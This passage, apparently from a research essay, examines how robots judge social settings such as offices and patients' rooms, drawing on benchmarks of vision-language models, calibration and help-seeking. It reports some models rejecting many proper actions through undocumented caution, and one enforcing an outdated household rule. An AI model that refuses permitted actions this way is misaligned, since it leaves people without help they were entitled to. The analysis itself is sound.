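For example, a robot that isn't allowed to touch a fragile vase is told "Get the vase" when there are two vases in the room. It says that it will bring the plastic one and explains why it can't bring the other. This avoids having to ask a question, but the robot may bring the wrong object if the person meant a third vase that it hasn't seen. The researchers suggest that it should ask for confirmation when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences.

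In a test of the remedy, 80 people each watched one of two videos. In both, a man alone in an office tells Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either one because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal considered the theft less permissible (Bayes factor 18.7) and were much less likely to think the robot would find it permissible (Bayes factor about 12,900). They also rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate.

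Since the command was the same in both videos, it can't explain the difference. But no group heard the command without a reply, so the difference may have arisen because the refusal strengthened the norm, not because the question weakened it. The video with the question also ended before the robot would have refused. Across the experiments, the evidence that people misjudge the robot is stronger than the evidence that they relax their own standards. All the evidence comes from ratings people gave right after reading or watching a short scene.

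The wording of a refusal also matters. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) studied commands that were both wrong and physically difficult for the robot, such as throwing a cup of hot coffee at someone. They conclude that the robot should always give the moral reason. If it says only that its arms are too weak, it implies that it would obey if they were stronger.

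Asking a person, like the plan check described earlier, can fail if the robot has misread its setting. Suppose a visitor tells the delivery robot to take a picture of "her", and there are two women in the room. If the robot has mistaken a patient's room for an office, it has no rule about cameras to apply, so it accepts both readings and asks which woman the visitor means. Designers could prevent this by having the robot check each reading under every plausible setting. If a reading passes in an office but fails in a patient's room, the robot should first ask what kind of room it is in.

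The experiments dealt with destruction and theft, so they don't show whether questions about manners have the same effect. A polite person would ask "May I come in?" at a patient's door, while "Shall I film the bed by the window or the one by the door?" is closer to the question about the cash boxes.

### When the question itself disturbs someone

So far a question has cost 0.5 in every setting. But if the robot speaks at the door and a patient is asleep inside, it wakes the patient. Suppose the question costs 0.2 in an office and 6 in a patient's room. At 15%, asking then costs

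`0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 6 = 1.07`

before the robot has done anything else, which is more than the 0.85 for simply following patient's-room norms. With these prices, asking pays only between about 1.4% and 11.8%. The robot can't know what its question will cost until it has the answer, much as Pepper had to film a bathroom to find out that it was one where filming was forbidden.

The robot can avoid this by asking somebody outside the room. The penalty for sending a silent message to the ward desk is the same whether or not the patient is asleep. The message still interrupts a nurse, though, and interruptions add up. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, warn that robots annoy people by asking too often or at the wrong time. Their planner therefore considers both the person and the circumstances when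 estimating how willing somebody is to help. A hospital could similarly set the penalty above 0.5 for questions asked during the medication round.

Sometimes a robot doesn't have time to ask. If staff are clearing the corridor for an emergency, a robot that stops to ask is in their way, so it should move aside first.

### Whom to ask

Often there is nobody beside the robot. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso studied robots that need a person at a particular spot, for instance to press a lift button. They argue that such a robot should go and find someone if nobody comes, and should weigh the expected wait against the trip and the interruption to someone in their office. It is easier to find someone to answer a question about a room, because the person doesn't have to come to the door. Robots on public roads have even fewer familiar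 people to ask. According to *Designing help-seeking strategies and affordances for non-humanoid robots in public spaces*, a thesis from Delft, asking people nearby doesn't yet seem to be a common strategy for robots that get stuck or lost there.

If two people disagree about what kind of room the robot is in, it can weigh their answers by how reliable they are. If two helpers are each right 90% of the time, their answers cancel out and the chance of a patient's room returns to 15%, but the robot has lost one point if each question carries a penalty of 0.5. If a nurse is right 98% of the time and a visitor 80%, the nurse's answer counts for much more. When she says "patient's room" and the visitor says "office", the chance of a patient's room is about 68%. When they say the reverse, it is about 1.4%, and the robot can drive in. These figures assume that the two err independently, which is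 wrong if both have just read the same outdated sign.

People may also agree about what kind of room it is but disagree about what the robot may do there. The patient calls "come in" while the nurse, who is changing a dressing, says "wait". Both are right about where they are, so reliability scores don't help, and the hospital has to decide in advance who has authority over what. It could let the patient decide about the camera and the nurse about interruptions to treatment, and have the robot stay out if either of them says no. Having the robot stay out if either objects also gives some protection against people who answer in bad faith, such as someone who says the room is an office because they want the robot to film a patient.

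### Telling the robot in advance

The hospital can spare its staff many of the robot's questions by labelling the setting in advance. It can mark each room's use on the map, put the setting in the delivery order or fix a machine-readable sign beside the door. The robot can then identify the setting without asking a question that might wake someone.

The earlier calculation also limits how unreliable such a label may be. If the label "office" on the map is wrong 1% of the time, trusting it loses an average of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points, which is less than asking a question loses. Once the label is wrong more than 2.5% of the time, asking loses fewer points. If an ordinary office has a 0.1% chance of changing use each day, its label reaches this limit after about 25 days, and somebody should confirm it by then. A nurse's answer also becomes a label if the robot stores it, so it needs an expiry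 date for the same reason.

Labels go out of date too quickly in rooms whose use changes often. If a room has a 5% chance per hour of changing from an office to an examination room, a label is good for about half an hour. A timetable may help, but appointments overrun. If the timetable lists the room as an office and is right 98% of the time, trusting it loses 0.4 points on average, slightly less than asking. If it is right 95% of the time, trusting it loses 1 point, twice as much as asking.

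Staff can keep a label current with a sign that they turn when they start and finish an examination, though they will sometimes forget. If the sign normally shows "free" and a nurse forgets to turn it, the robot may drive in on a patient, which carries a 20-point penalty. If it normally shows "occupied", the same mistake leaves the robot waiting outside an empty room or an office, for a penalty of 1 point. The sign should therefore return to "occupied" by itself, so that the robot enters only after somebody has marked the room free.

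## Judging the action without naming the setting

A sign by the door helps the delivery robot because the robot's rules are sorted by setting. The robot could also work without that sorting, using the half-open door, the feet and the coat on the chair to judge whether driving in is acceptable without first deciding whether the room is an office.

### What a label leaves out

A label reduces everything the robot has sensed to a word or two, and the norms it retrieves depend only on those words. If a doctor is examining a patient in her office, the label "office" is correct but leads the robot to the wrong norms, even though the robot's camera also showed the patient's open shirt. Someone taking a work call at a kitchen table is in a kitchen and an office at once. A robot that judges each action can keep its voice down because of the call, however the room is labelled. It also doesn't need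 a complete list of settings. If nobody listed bathrooms, it may still recognise a toilet and turn its camera away.

Designers can divide settings more finely, but the number of settings grows quickly. *RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the circumstances that affect how a robot should behave into 20 dimensions with 816 detailed attributes. Place is only one of its six broad groups, alongside event, time, relationship, human and object. If each dimension had only two values that mattered, there would be over a million combinations, and no hospital could write a set of norms for each.

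The setting's label often makes no difference to whether an action is acceptable. In the survey by Sarathy and colleagues, people accepted about two thirds of the actions that came from other scenes. A robot that judges actions one at a time needs to resolve only the doubts that affect its next action.

The computer scientist Paul Dourish made a more basic objection in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004). He argued that engineers usually treat context as information that a system can collect. They assume that its limits can be defined in advance, that it stays stable, and that it is separate from what people are doing. Dourish thought that people produce context through their activity. Whether a fact counts as context depends on what they are doing at that moment, and they keep settling this among themselves. A nurse who draws a curtain and lowers her voice is turning the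 space into an examination room. The robot takes part too, because its knock may end the conversation that made the room private.

If Dourish is right, a better list of settings won't solve the problem, because the list fixes in advance what the people in the room are still working out. But his argument also counts against a model that judges an action from one photograph, since a photograph shows no interaction. Che and colleagues found that people were better at judging a robot's possible actions when they watched a video than when they saw a single frame from it.

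### How a model judges an action

A vision-language model divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch, and each piece of the written question, into a list of numbers. Its layers repeatedly mix these lists, so the numbers for "drive in" come to depend on the feet, the coat and the door. The model then gives a probability for each possible answer, such as "should do" or "should not do", without needing the word "office" at any step.

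For one openly available model, Che and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture most influenced its answer. In one video, these were a woman's hands and the ladder she was handling. In another, they were a worker's face and the wrench he was using on a pipe. A room label would have left out these details. But the maps don't show what kind of situation the model took the scene to be.

A robot can also weigh consequences in this way. Under the hospital's separate penalties for each choice, it should drive in only if the chance that this is wrong is below 3.2%, and it can apply that limit without knowing why driving in might be wrong. However, the limit assumes that the mistake is intruding on a patient. Interrupting two accountants discussing somebody's pay is also improper but does much less harm, so the model would have to estimate how serious the mistake is as well as how likely.

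### How well models do it

*RobotEQ* contains 2,035 scenes from a robot's point of view, of which 1,812 are AI-generated images and 223 are real photographs. The scenes cover 56 kinds of place and service, from pharmacies to temples. A language model proposed things the robot might do next, and at least three people voted on each. The researchers dropped behaviours that could be judged without the picture. This left 3,171 behaviours, of which people considered 2,004 proper and 1,167 improper.

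Because proper behaviours are more common, a program that always answered "proper" would be right 63% of the time. The main score, macro-F1, guards against this. It first calculates an F1 score for each of the two answers:

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)`

For "proper", precision is the share of the model's "proper" answers that are right, and recall is the share of proper behaviours that the model labels "proper". Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "proper" and "improper". The program that always answers "proper" has an F1 score of 77 for "proper" and 0 for "improper", so its macro-F1 is only about 39.

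The best model, GPT-5.5 from April 2026, scored 73.9, compared with 89.6 for people. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the answer key is a majority vote of human annotators. Newer models have come out since, but a newer model isn't always better at this task. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models did use the pictures, since their scores, like people's, fell substantially without them. Nearly all the models tested also did worse when the researchers blurred or distorted the pictures. Fisheye distortion lowered scores especially sharply, which matters for robots because many have wide-angle cameras.

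GPT-5.5's mistakes included both too much intervention and too little. In a pharmacy where children were reaching for dangerous drugs, it approved of the robot moving between them and the shelf and blocking their hands with its body. The annotators found this too forceful and preferred a gentler approach. In a home where a man was changing his clothes with the bedroom door open, the model was too cautious to have the robot close the door, which would have protected his privacy.

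The newer video test has over 2,000 short videos and more than 16,000 judged actions. On the real videos, the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a macro-F1 of 79.1, compared with 90.9 for people.

| Real videos | Proper actions rejected | Improper actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.0% | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2 8B | 0.4% | 82.1% |

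GPT-5.6 Luna approved only slightly more improper actions than people did, so most of its shortfall came from rejecting actions that were fine. It behaves much like a robot with a cautious fallback, although nobody chose or documented that caution. LLaVA-OneVision-2, a small model that a hospital could run on its own computers, approved almost every action. If a hospital replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with LLaVA-OneVision-2, its robot could go from waiting needlessly to intruding on patients, even though its written rules hadn't changed.

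*RobotEQ* also tested whether written norms help. Giving GPT-5.5 the document of norms for its role changed its score on the generated scenes from 72.4 to 72.2. Doing the same for Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash, a weaker model, raised its score from 60.3 to 69.2. This supports dropping the setting label, at least for strong models, since looking up norms by label adds little to what they already know.

That may not hold for norms less familiar to the models. *NormViz* (2026) asked models how acceptable the behaviour in a picture is in a named country. The best models reached about 25% on its main score, and only 45.3% even with help in perceiving the picture. *RobotEQ*'s annotators came from a narrow cultural background, so its results are weak evidence of how models judge scenes elsewhere.

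The test isn't entirely free of labels either. The question includes the robot's role, such as teaching assistant, which reveals much of the setting. The delivery robot has the same role at every door, so it would get no such hint.

### Following norms and finding out which apply

*LUDIUS* comes closer to what Dourish had in mind, because simulated residents react to what the robot says and does. It has 750 scored episodes across six simulated weeks. One week of 100 episodes follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and tests norms specific to that household. Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 passed 87% of these episodes, and GPT-4o passed 37%.

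Models probably don't pass just because they already know Korean customs, since they nearly always still pass when the rules are reversed. Kim and colleagues ran this test on 11 episodes with seven models, and 56 of the 57 original passes held. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used both hands to give an elder an object under the original rule and only one hand under the reversed rule. In the one failure, Gemini 4 Argon used up its allowance of calls by repeatedly searching its memory, so the failure isn't evidence that it acted from habit.

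We can reasonably infer that these models act on the norms they receive, even when those norms go against custom. But the robot was always told whose home it was in, and its instructions contained only that home's rules. To test for misreadings, the researchers would have to put the rules for both an office and a patient's room in the same prompt, then place the robot at the half-open door without telling it which room is behind it.

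*NormGym* (2026) indicates how much harder it is to discover a norm than to follow a known one. The best ordinary agent, Claude Opus 5, completed its task about 96% of the time, but did so while keeping to the norm only 51–55% of the time. A language model that knew the norm in advance managed both in 89–91% of cases. People managed both in 88% of cases without that help.

One episode in *LUDIUS* does involve a change of setting. Emma wants something filling before an exam. The family had set aside rice cakes and other dishes for a ceremony, but Grandma has since said that everyone may share them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 took this into account and gave Emma the rice cakes. Kimi K3 told her that the ceremony dishes were still off limits, following a real household norm that no longer applied. The mistake was easy to spot because the robot gave its reason aloud.

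### Misreadings inside the judgement

If the robot only answers "should do", nobody can see a misreading of this kind. A model that judges actions directly can still treat a patient's room as an office. In effect, its answer combines two things:

`P(improper) = Σ P(s) × P(improper in s), summed over all settings s`

Like the averaged interval for the camera rule, this single figure doesn't show where the doubt comes from. Suppose driving in after one knock is improper at 5% of offices and 95% of patients' rooms. A model that puts the chance of an office at 85% should then report an 18.5% chance that the action is improper. A model that puts the chance of an office at 100%, but estimates that 18.5% of office workers would object, should report the same figure. The hospital's bed list would resolve only the first model's doubt, which is about whether the room is an office.

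A model that mistakes one setting for another will often still approve of the right action, because different settings permit many of the same actions. It can pass many tests before one involves an action that only one of the two settings permits.

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to catching this. It has 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person video clips. For each clip, the model chooses the most appropriate next action and the best justification for it. A language model wrote the wrong options by changing the situation, such as people's roles or the stage of the activity, and proposing an action that would be right in the changed version. A wrong answer may therefore be the right one for a different setting. In the paper's example, a person walking a dog by a road should keep it on a lead, but if the dog were a guide dog and its owner blind, the owner should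 let the dog guide them.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification in 53.7% of cases, up from 45% for the best model in an earlier version of *EgoNormia*. People scored 92.4%. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 22.1%, slightly below the 25.3% a program could score by always choosing the same option. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

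Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions and attributed over 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception. They count misinterpreted situations as failures of normative reasoning, so the perception figure doesn't count every misread scene. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a scene for a leg press exercise and chose to support the "lift". Working from a written description, o3-mini took housework for entertainment and overlooked that the women needed help. Nobody had asked either model to name the setting, but each did so incorrectly and acted on the mistake. The researchers could tell only because the models had written out their reasoning.

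A more recent experiment suggests that models confuse roles. *EgoGapBench* (2026) used 543 of the same questions and added an option describing something that was happening in the video. Models often chose it, and their accuracy fell. Adding a random action didn't have this effect. A delivery robot with the same weakness might see a nurse walk in without knocking and conclude that it may do the same.

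### What people can do with a label

Defenders of labels can reply that a label is useful even when it is wrong. If the robot logs "office, 85%", a manager can compare that with what the room was used for that day and count how often the robot mistakes one setting for another. A nurse can correct the label in one sentence, and the correction changes how the robot knocks, speaks, films and waits. If the robot is unsure, it can ask which setting it is in. If it logs only "drive in: should do", the manager can't tell whether it misread the room or had the wrong norms for it.

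Labels also take less work to test. Staff can check the robot's labels at 62 doors by naming 62 rooms, but if the robot judges 20 actions directly, they need to make 1,240 judgements at the same doors. Staff can also correct one entry in a table of norms without changing the others, whereas retraining a model to fix one judgement may alter others that they have already checked.

These are strong advantages, but they depend on somebody comparing the labels with the real rooms. Without that comparison, a robot that mistakes a patient's room for an office produces a log showing full compliance with office norms. Nobody can usefully correct a label, either, if the list has no suitable entry, as with the doctor's office that serves as an examination room.

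Asking the model for its reasons recovers some of the lost information, but a model can choose the right action and still give the wrong reason for it. In Rezaei and colleagues' test, o4-mini chose the right action in 60.2% of cases but chose both the right action and the right justification in only 50.0%, so about one in six of its correct actions came with a wrong justification.

Zhao and colleagues tried something between a label and a bare judgement. They trained a model to write a two-sentence note describing the scene and its norms, which they passed to the model that plans the robot's actions. Someone at the hospital could read and correct the note, and the model that writes it isn't limited to a list of settings. One of the researchers checked the notes and found 67.3% of them correct, with large differences between types of task. The planner still received the full picture, so a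 correct note doesn't prove that the planner used it.

How much a written description helps seems to depend on who writes it. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier comparison, descriptions written by people more than tripled the planner's score. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), which covered five norms, GPT-4o was right 98.75% of the time from text and 92.5% from images. But when Rezaei and colleagues replaced the video with a description by Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8% to 21.0%. Like a label, a description of about 200 words can still leave out the detail that the judgment depends on.

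The hospital can also give the robot a label, such as "patient's room, according to the bed list", along with the camera picture, so that the model judges each action from both. The reversed rules in *LUDIUS* suggest this could work, since models that follow unfamiliar rules in their instructions will probably take account of a room's stated use. But for the same reason, an outdated label could mislead them.

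To prevent a wrong setting label from influencing the model, the hospital could keep the label out of the prompt and afterwards compare the model's judgment with the norms for the listed setting. If the norms allow the robot to drive in but the model judges this improper, the robot stops at the door and messages the ward desk. Suppose the label is wrong at 15% of patients' rooms and the model wrongly approves of driving into 20% of patients' rooms. If these errors are independent, both occur at only 3% of the rooms. They won't be independent if the label also comes from the robot's camera, because a half-drawn curtain can then cause both errors, so the hospital should take the label from the bed list or the map.

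## How often robots misread settings, and whether they can tell

A half-drawn curtain can mislead a robot whether it labels the setting or makes a direct judgement, but how much this matters depends on how often robots misread rooms. The other views depend on this too. A guess that takes into account how bad each mistake would be needs good probabilities, and a robot can fall back on caution or ask somebody only if it notices that it is unsure.

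### A field study and its baseline

Nigam and Riek ran one of the few tests of setting recognition on a real robot among ordinary passers-by. They raised the sensors on a small wheeled base to human height and added a tablet and a voice recorder. A person steered the robot through 169 encounters in study, dining and lobby areas. The first set of recordings had 60 encounters and the second had 109, with months between recording days. They collected ten samples per encounter, each with one image and one second of sound.

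Their first program identified the kind of area correctly 87.16% of the time when the training and test samples came from the same pool. Its accuracy fell to 52.11% when they trained it on the first set and tested it on the second.

Some of that drop may come from how the first figure was produced. Ten samples from one encounter look and sound nearly alike, and the paper doesn't mention keeping them on the same side of the split between training and test data. If the program split them at random, almost every test sample had close copies in the training data. The researchers later repeated the comparison with other classifiers, and the two best scored 98% and 99% within the first set but 55% and 60% on the second.

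They then replaced raw brightness with a summary of each image's overall layout, which changes less with the lighting. This raised accuracy on the second set to 78.07%. The paper compares its results with random guessing, which would be right a third of the time for three kinds of area. But the areas weren't equally common, so a fairer comparison is a program that always gives the most common answer:

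| Question | Best result from sound | Best result from images | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of area is this? | 74.31% | 78.07% | "Lobby": 810/1,090 = 74.31% |
| Is it appropriate to interrupt? | 70.64% | 54.86% | "No": 770/1,090 = 70.64% |

The sound results match the baselines to two decimal places. The classifiers had probably learned to give one answer to nearly everything, although other mixtures of right and wrong answers could produce the same totals. The original 52.11% was well below what the robot would have scored by always answering "lobby".

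Accuracy exceeds the baseline only when images are used to identify the kind of area, and then by 41 of 1,090 samples. Each encounter supplied ten samples, so the difference is equivalent to about four encounters. If samples from the same encounter tend to be right or wrong together, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 86%, which includes the baseline. The methods are old, and modern networks extract far more information from images, so these rates are weak evidence of how often today's robots misread settings. Researchers can still easily make the same two measurement mistakes, testing on near-copies and ignoring the most common answer.

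### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose two delivery robots each visit 1,000 doors, of which 850 lead to offices and 150 to patients' rooms. The figures are invented.

| True setting | Robot A: "office" | Robot A: "patient's room" | Robot B: "office" | Robot B: "patient's room" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (850) | 850 | 0 | 703 | 147 |
| Patient's room (150) | 150 | 0 | 3 | 147 |

Both robots are 85% accurate, reading 850 of 1,000 doors correctly. Robot A misreads all 150 patients' rooms, while Robot B misreads three of them and 147 other rooms. Each robot follows the norms for the setting it thinks it has found. If an intrusion carries a penalty of 20 points and a needless wait 1 point, A loses 3,000 points and B loses 207.

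Engineers call such a table a confusion matrix. Each row is a true setting and each column a label, so a hospital can multiply each entry by its own penalty. The hospital can also separate compatible confusions from incompatible ones, as Mozos and colleagues suggest.

Nigam and Riek published no confusion matrix, so we can learn very little from their classifier's 78.07% accuracy about which settings it misread. It classified 851 samples correctly. These could have been all 810 lobby samples and 41 of the 180 dining samples, with none of the 100 study samples. They could also have been every study and dining sample and all but 239 of the lobby samples. A robot making the first set of errors would chat in study areas, and one making the second would sometimes whisper in lobbies.

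Some competitions have scored errors more strictly. *Towards an Accurate and Effective Robot Vision* (2025) describes a 2012 contest in which programs had to label nine rooms on one office floor, with much darker lighting in the test recordings. Programs lost a point for each wrong answer, and one group finished below zero. The contest deducted the same amount for every mistake, so even a good score wouldn't show whether a program avoided the more serious ones.

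### Room recognition in 2025 and 2026

In *Indoor scene recognition in vision-and-language navigation*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2025) collected 7,283 images of ten kinds of room from photo-realistic scans of ordinary buildings. Some kinds of room were much rarer than others, so they generated extra training views. Their best model misread about one image in four (75.9% accuracy).

The published figures for hospitals are much worse. In *Contextual Reasoning in Healthcare Social Robotics*, Pallonetto, D'Arco and Rossi tested five small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on 160 images of places such as waiting areas, patient rooms, operating rooms and corridors. They deliberately chose views that showed only part of a room or had few clues. The models were right in 34% to 39% of cases. Guessing among four equally common kinds of place would give 25%.

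The researchers also gave the models descriptions of artificial background sounds. They had created each sound from a caption of the image and a hand-written label for the room, so the description could give the answer away. One model's score rose from 37.0% to 46.1%, and the other four didn't improve. Pallonetto and colleagues blame the images and sounds more than the models. They may be right, since some of the images may not contain enough evidence for anyone to identify the setting, but they report no human score to compare against. Still, a robot at a half-open door gets this kind of view, so the result is more relevant to it than a test on tidy photographs of whole rooms. Larger models would probably do better.

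Limited knowledge of hospitals may also be a problem. *Specialized Foundation Models for Intelligent Operating Rooms* (2025) found that general models of the time, including GPT-4o, did poorly on questions about operating rooms and often made up answers about sterility rules. A model trained for operating rooms did better. However, the questions didn't test whether the models could identify the room.

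*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on unfamiliar buildings. The researchers had eleven vision-language models control a simulated robot in 16 buildings, four of them clinics. During an evacuation alarm, the robot had to explore the building, record its rooms and objects, and choose the safest room for people to gather in. Gemini 4 Argon entered 98% of the rooms and saw 80% of the objects when a program kept its notes. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each saw slightly under 60% of the objects, and the eight openly available models averaged 39%. A robot that misses most of the objects in a room may well miss the patient monitor that would show it is in a clinic. The three commercial models could probably do better, because the researchers turned their reasoning off or down to save money.

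At every step, the model had to label each known room with one of 22 types, including private office, doctor's office, examination room and treatment room. None of the study's 18 measures gives the share of these labels that were correct. One measure checks the reasons the model gives for its final choice, but it combines claims about room types with claims about objects, doorways and size. The simulator has each room's true type, so researchers could presumably build a confusion matrix from the recorded answers to show how often current models mistake an examination room for an office.

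La Malfa and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong label by swapping the names of two rooms in finished runs and asking the models for their final choice again. The objects, doors and image stayed the same. The commercial models switched to the room that now had the name of their original choice in 22% of runs, compared with 5% when nothing had changed. The open models did so in 33% of runs, compared with 9%. GPT-6 Sol went from 4% to 35%, while Gemini 4 Argon stayed at 5%.

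This comes close to the missing test of a robot that starts from a false label. It suggests that many models would keep treating a room as an office even when their own list of objects included a hospital bed, and that at least one would not. The researchers also swapped the names in the model's notes on its last few steps, so some models may have relied more on their own earlier reasoning than on the label.

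Models can also rely too heavily on one view of a place. In *AcrossPlace* (2026), a program had to match written descriptions to photographs of particular places. It ranked the right place first for 19.7% of descriptions when it searched the photographs the descriptions came from, but for only 12.3% when it searched other photographs of the same places. Recognising one particular place is harder than telling an office from a ward, so the low scores matter less than the drop. A hospital that tests its robot on the same pictures used to set it up will overestimate the robot's accuracy.

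The evidence from real robots is mostly about their behaviour. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) tested a robot that uses a vision-language model to choose a polite path past people. The model received only the current frame, so it could miss a long queue that continued outside the picture. It could also make mistakes when several activities were happening at once. Thompson and colleagues found that researchers rarely define "social context", which makes results hard to compare across studies.

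No published study appears to measure how often a robot running a current model misidentifies the type of room it is in at a working hospital. Anyone who quotes a rate is extrapolating from results in still images, homes or simulations.

### Kinds of place the robot has never seen

Pepper's filter for unfamiliar places was right about four times in five, on five trials. Novelty detection has been studied for a decade, but much of that work tests a different task from Pepper's. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes a widely used test in which a program trained to recognise objects must flag 10,000 photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and forest paths, as unfamiliar. A robot that knows kitchens and offices has to notice that a bathroom is new, which is probably harder because one room can look much like another.

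Vision-language models have learned from so many pictures that few ordinary rooms are new to them. A model that can answer freely will probably label a bathroom correctly even if the hospital forgot to list it. The robot would then have the right label but no norms for it, which software can detect easily. But designers often make the model choose from a list. The 22-entry list in La Malfa and colleagues' study has "bedroom" and "treatment room" but no entry for a hospital patient's room, so on a ward the model would have to pick one of those or "other".

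Designers can also let the model decline to classify a room. *D-VLC* (2026), a system for teams of robots, allows the answer "unknown" when a robot has seen too little of a room. This helps only if the model answers "unknown" for the rooms it would otherwise misclassify. Engineers could check this by removing one room type at a time from the list of categories and counting how often the model answers "unknown" for rooms of that type instead of choosing another category.

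Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because rooms of a kind not on the list are rare. Suppose 10 doors in 1,000 lead to such rooms, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of ordinary rooms. It raises about 59 alarms, and 9 of them are real. If the robot asks a nurse each time, and each question loses half a point, the 50 false alarms lose 25 points. That loss is worth accepting if each of the nine mistakes avoided would have been as bad as driving in on a patient. The nurses may still object, because they get about five unnecessary questions for every useful one.

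### Whether stated confidence carries information

Calibration is the match between how sure a system is and how often it is right. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

`ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|`

A system can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 and still be useless. If 85% of the doors in a hospital lead to offices, a robot that reports "office, 85%" at every door has an ECE of 0, even though it can't tell one door from another. With a threshold of 4.8%, it would wait outside every door.

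Engineers therefore also need to know whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

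*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models on 100 photographs of food with four possible answers each, then repeated the test with the pictures darkened, blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged 87% to 90% in every condition. It looked well calibrated on clean pictures, where it was right 99% of the time. In the darkest pictures it was right 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 87%. The other model rarely gave a usable confidence figure.

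Ferdous also looked at the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, which anyone who runs an open model can read. For Qwen2-VL-2B, this probability separated right from wrong answers far better than the confidence the model stated, with AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions. Some of these scores rest on very few mistakes, since a model that is 99% accurate on 100 pictures makes only one. In the darkest pictures, where the model made many mistakes, AUROC fell to 0.62, with a margin of error that included 0.5, the level expected by chance.

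Ferdous fitted a recalibration on clean images, which reduced the calibration error in most conditions but raised it from 0.65 to 0.76 in severe low light. A hospital robot calibrated by day could have the same problem at night. He recommends checking the quality of each image before the model processes it. That seems sensible for a robot, because a dark picture is easy to detect even when nothing in it is recognisable. La Malfa and colleagues found a related weakness in larger models. Under simulated emergency lighting, the share of visible objects that the models recorded correctly fell by about 30 percentage points. Distorted pictures also lowered most models' scores in *RobotEQ*.

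Training can improve stated confidence by some measures. *VL-Calibration* (2026) argues that a single confidence score mixes up errors of seeing with errors of reasoning, and trains models to give a separate score for each. A robot that is unsure what is behind the door could then look again, and one that is unsure what follows from it might ask a question. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this training on two models and found that it lowered the calibration error without tying confidence more closely to the steps that led to the answer. The link was weakest for what the models had seen, and their scores, though more accurate on average, were still poor evidence about any particular picture.

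None of this evidence comes from tests of how robots read settings. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a field study with a rubbish-collecting robot, reports how accurately a model read people's signals, but notes that it did not establish whether the outputs were calibrated probabilities fit for making decisions. *Lightweight Structured Multimodal Reasoning for Clinical Scene Understanding in Robotics* (Jha and Ehrlich, 2025) lists uncertainty estimation among the weaknesses of the vision-language models of the time. There is therefore no tested probability yet to compare with the 4.8% threshold, and a hospital that wants one has to collect the data at its own doors.

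### Why more frames can add confidence without evidence

Looking for longer can make a robot with a video camera overconfident if it treats near-identical frames as independent evidence. Suppose one frame of the half-open door favours an office over a patient's room by four to one, and the robot started with even odds. The chance of a patient's room is then 20%, so the robot waits. The next frame looks the same. If the robot multiplies the odds by four again, its estimate falls to 5.9%, and after a third frame it falls to 1.5%. At 30 frames a second, the robot takes a tenth of a second to pass its threshold and the point where it would have asked a nurse.

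Multiplying is correct only if the frames are independent given the setting. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) explains why they usually aren't. If neither the robot nor the scene moves, successive images differ only by sensor noise. Whatever made the first frame misleading, such as the coat that hides the bed rail, is in the others too.

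The paper proposes treating each image as a mixture of new evidence and repetition:

`P(image | setting, earlier images) = w × P(image | setting) + (1 − w) × P(image | earlier images)`

Here w is the chance that the image is independent of what came before. Suppose the image has a probability of 0.8 in an office and 0.2 in a patient's room, and is certain to appear again if it is a repeat. With w at 0.1, the second frame multiplies the odds of an office by 0.98/0.92, or about 1.07, instead of 4. After ten frames the odds are about seven to one, compared with about a million to one if the robot simply multiplied by 4 each time. But after five seconds of the same view, the odds would still be close to 50,000 to one, so w should be almost zero while the robot stands still and rise only when it moves to a new viewpoint.

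Moving to get another view gives a robot limited help, because the same model interprets every view. According to *Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps* (2026), systems that build labelled maps have trusted the model's labels and reduced noise by averaging or Bayesian updating. Averaging removes random errors but not consistent ones. If the model mistakes every examination couch for a sofa, it will do so from every angle, and the map will record a sofa with high confidence. The paper proposes correcting the reliability assigned to the labels using the robot's own measurements of shape and distance, which don't come from the model.

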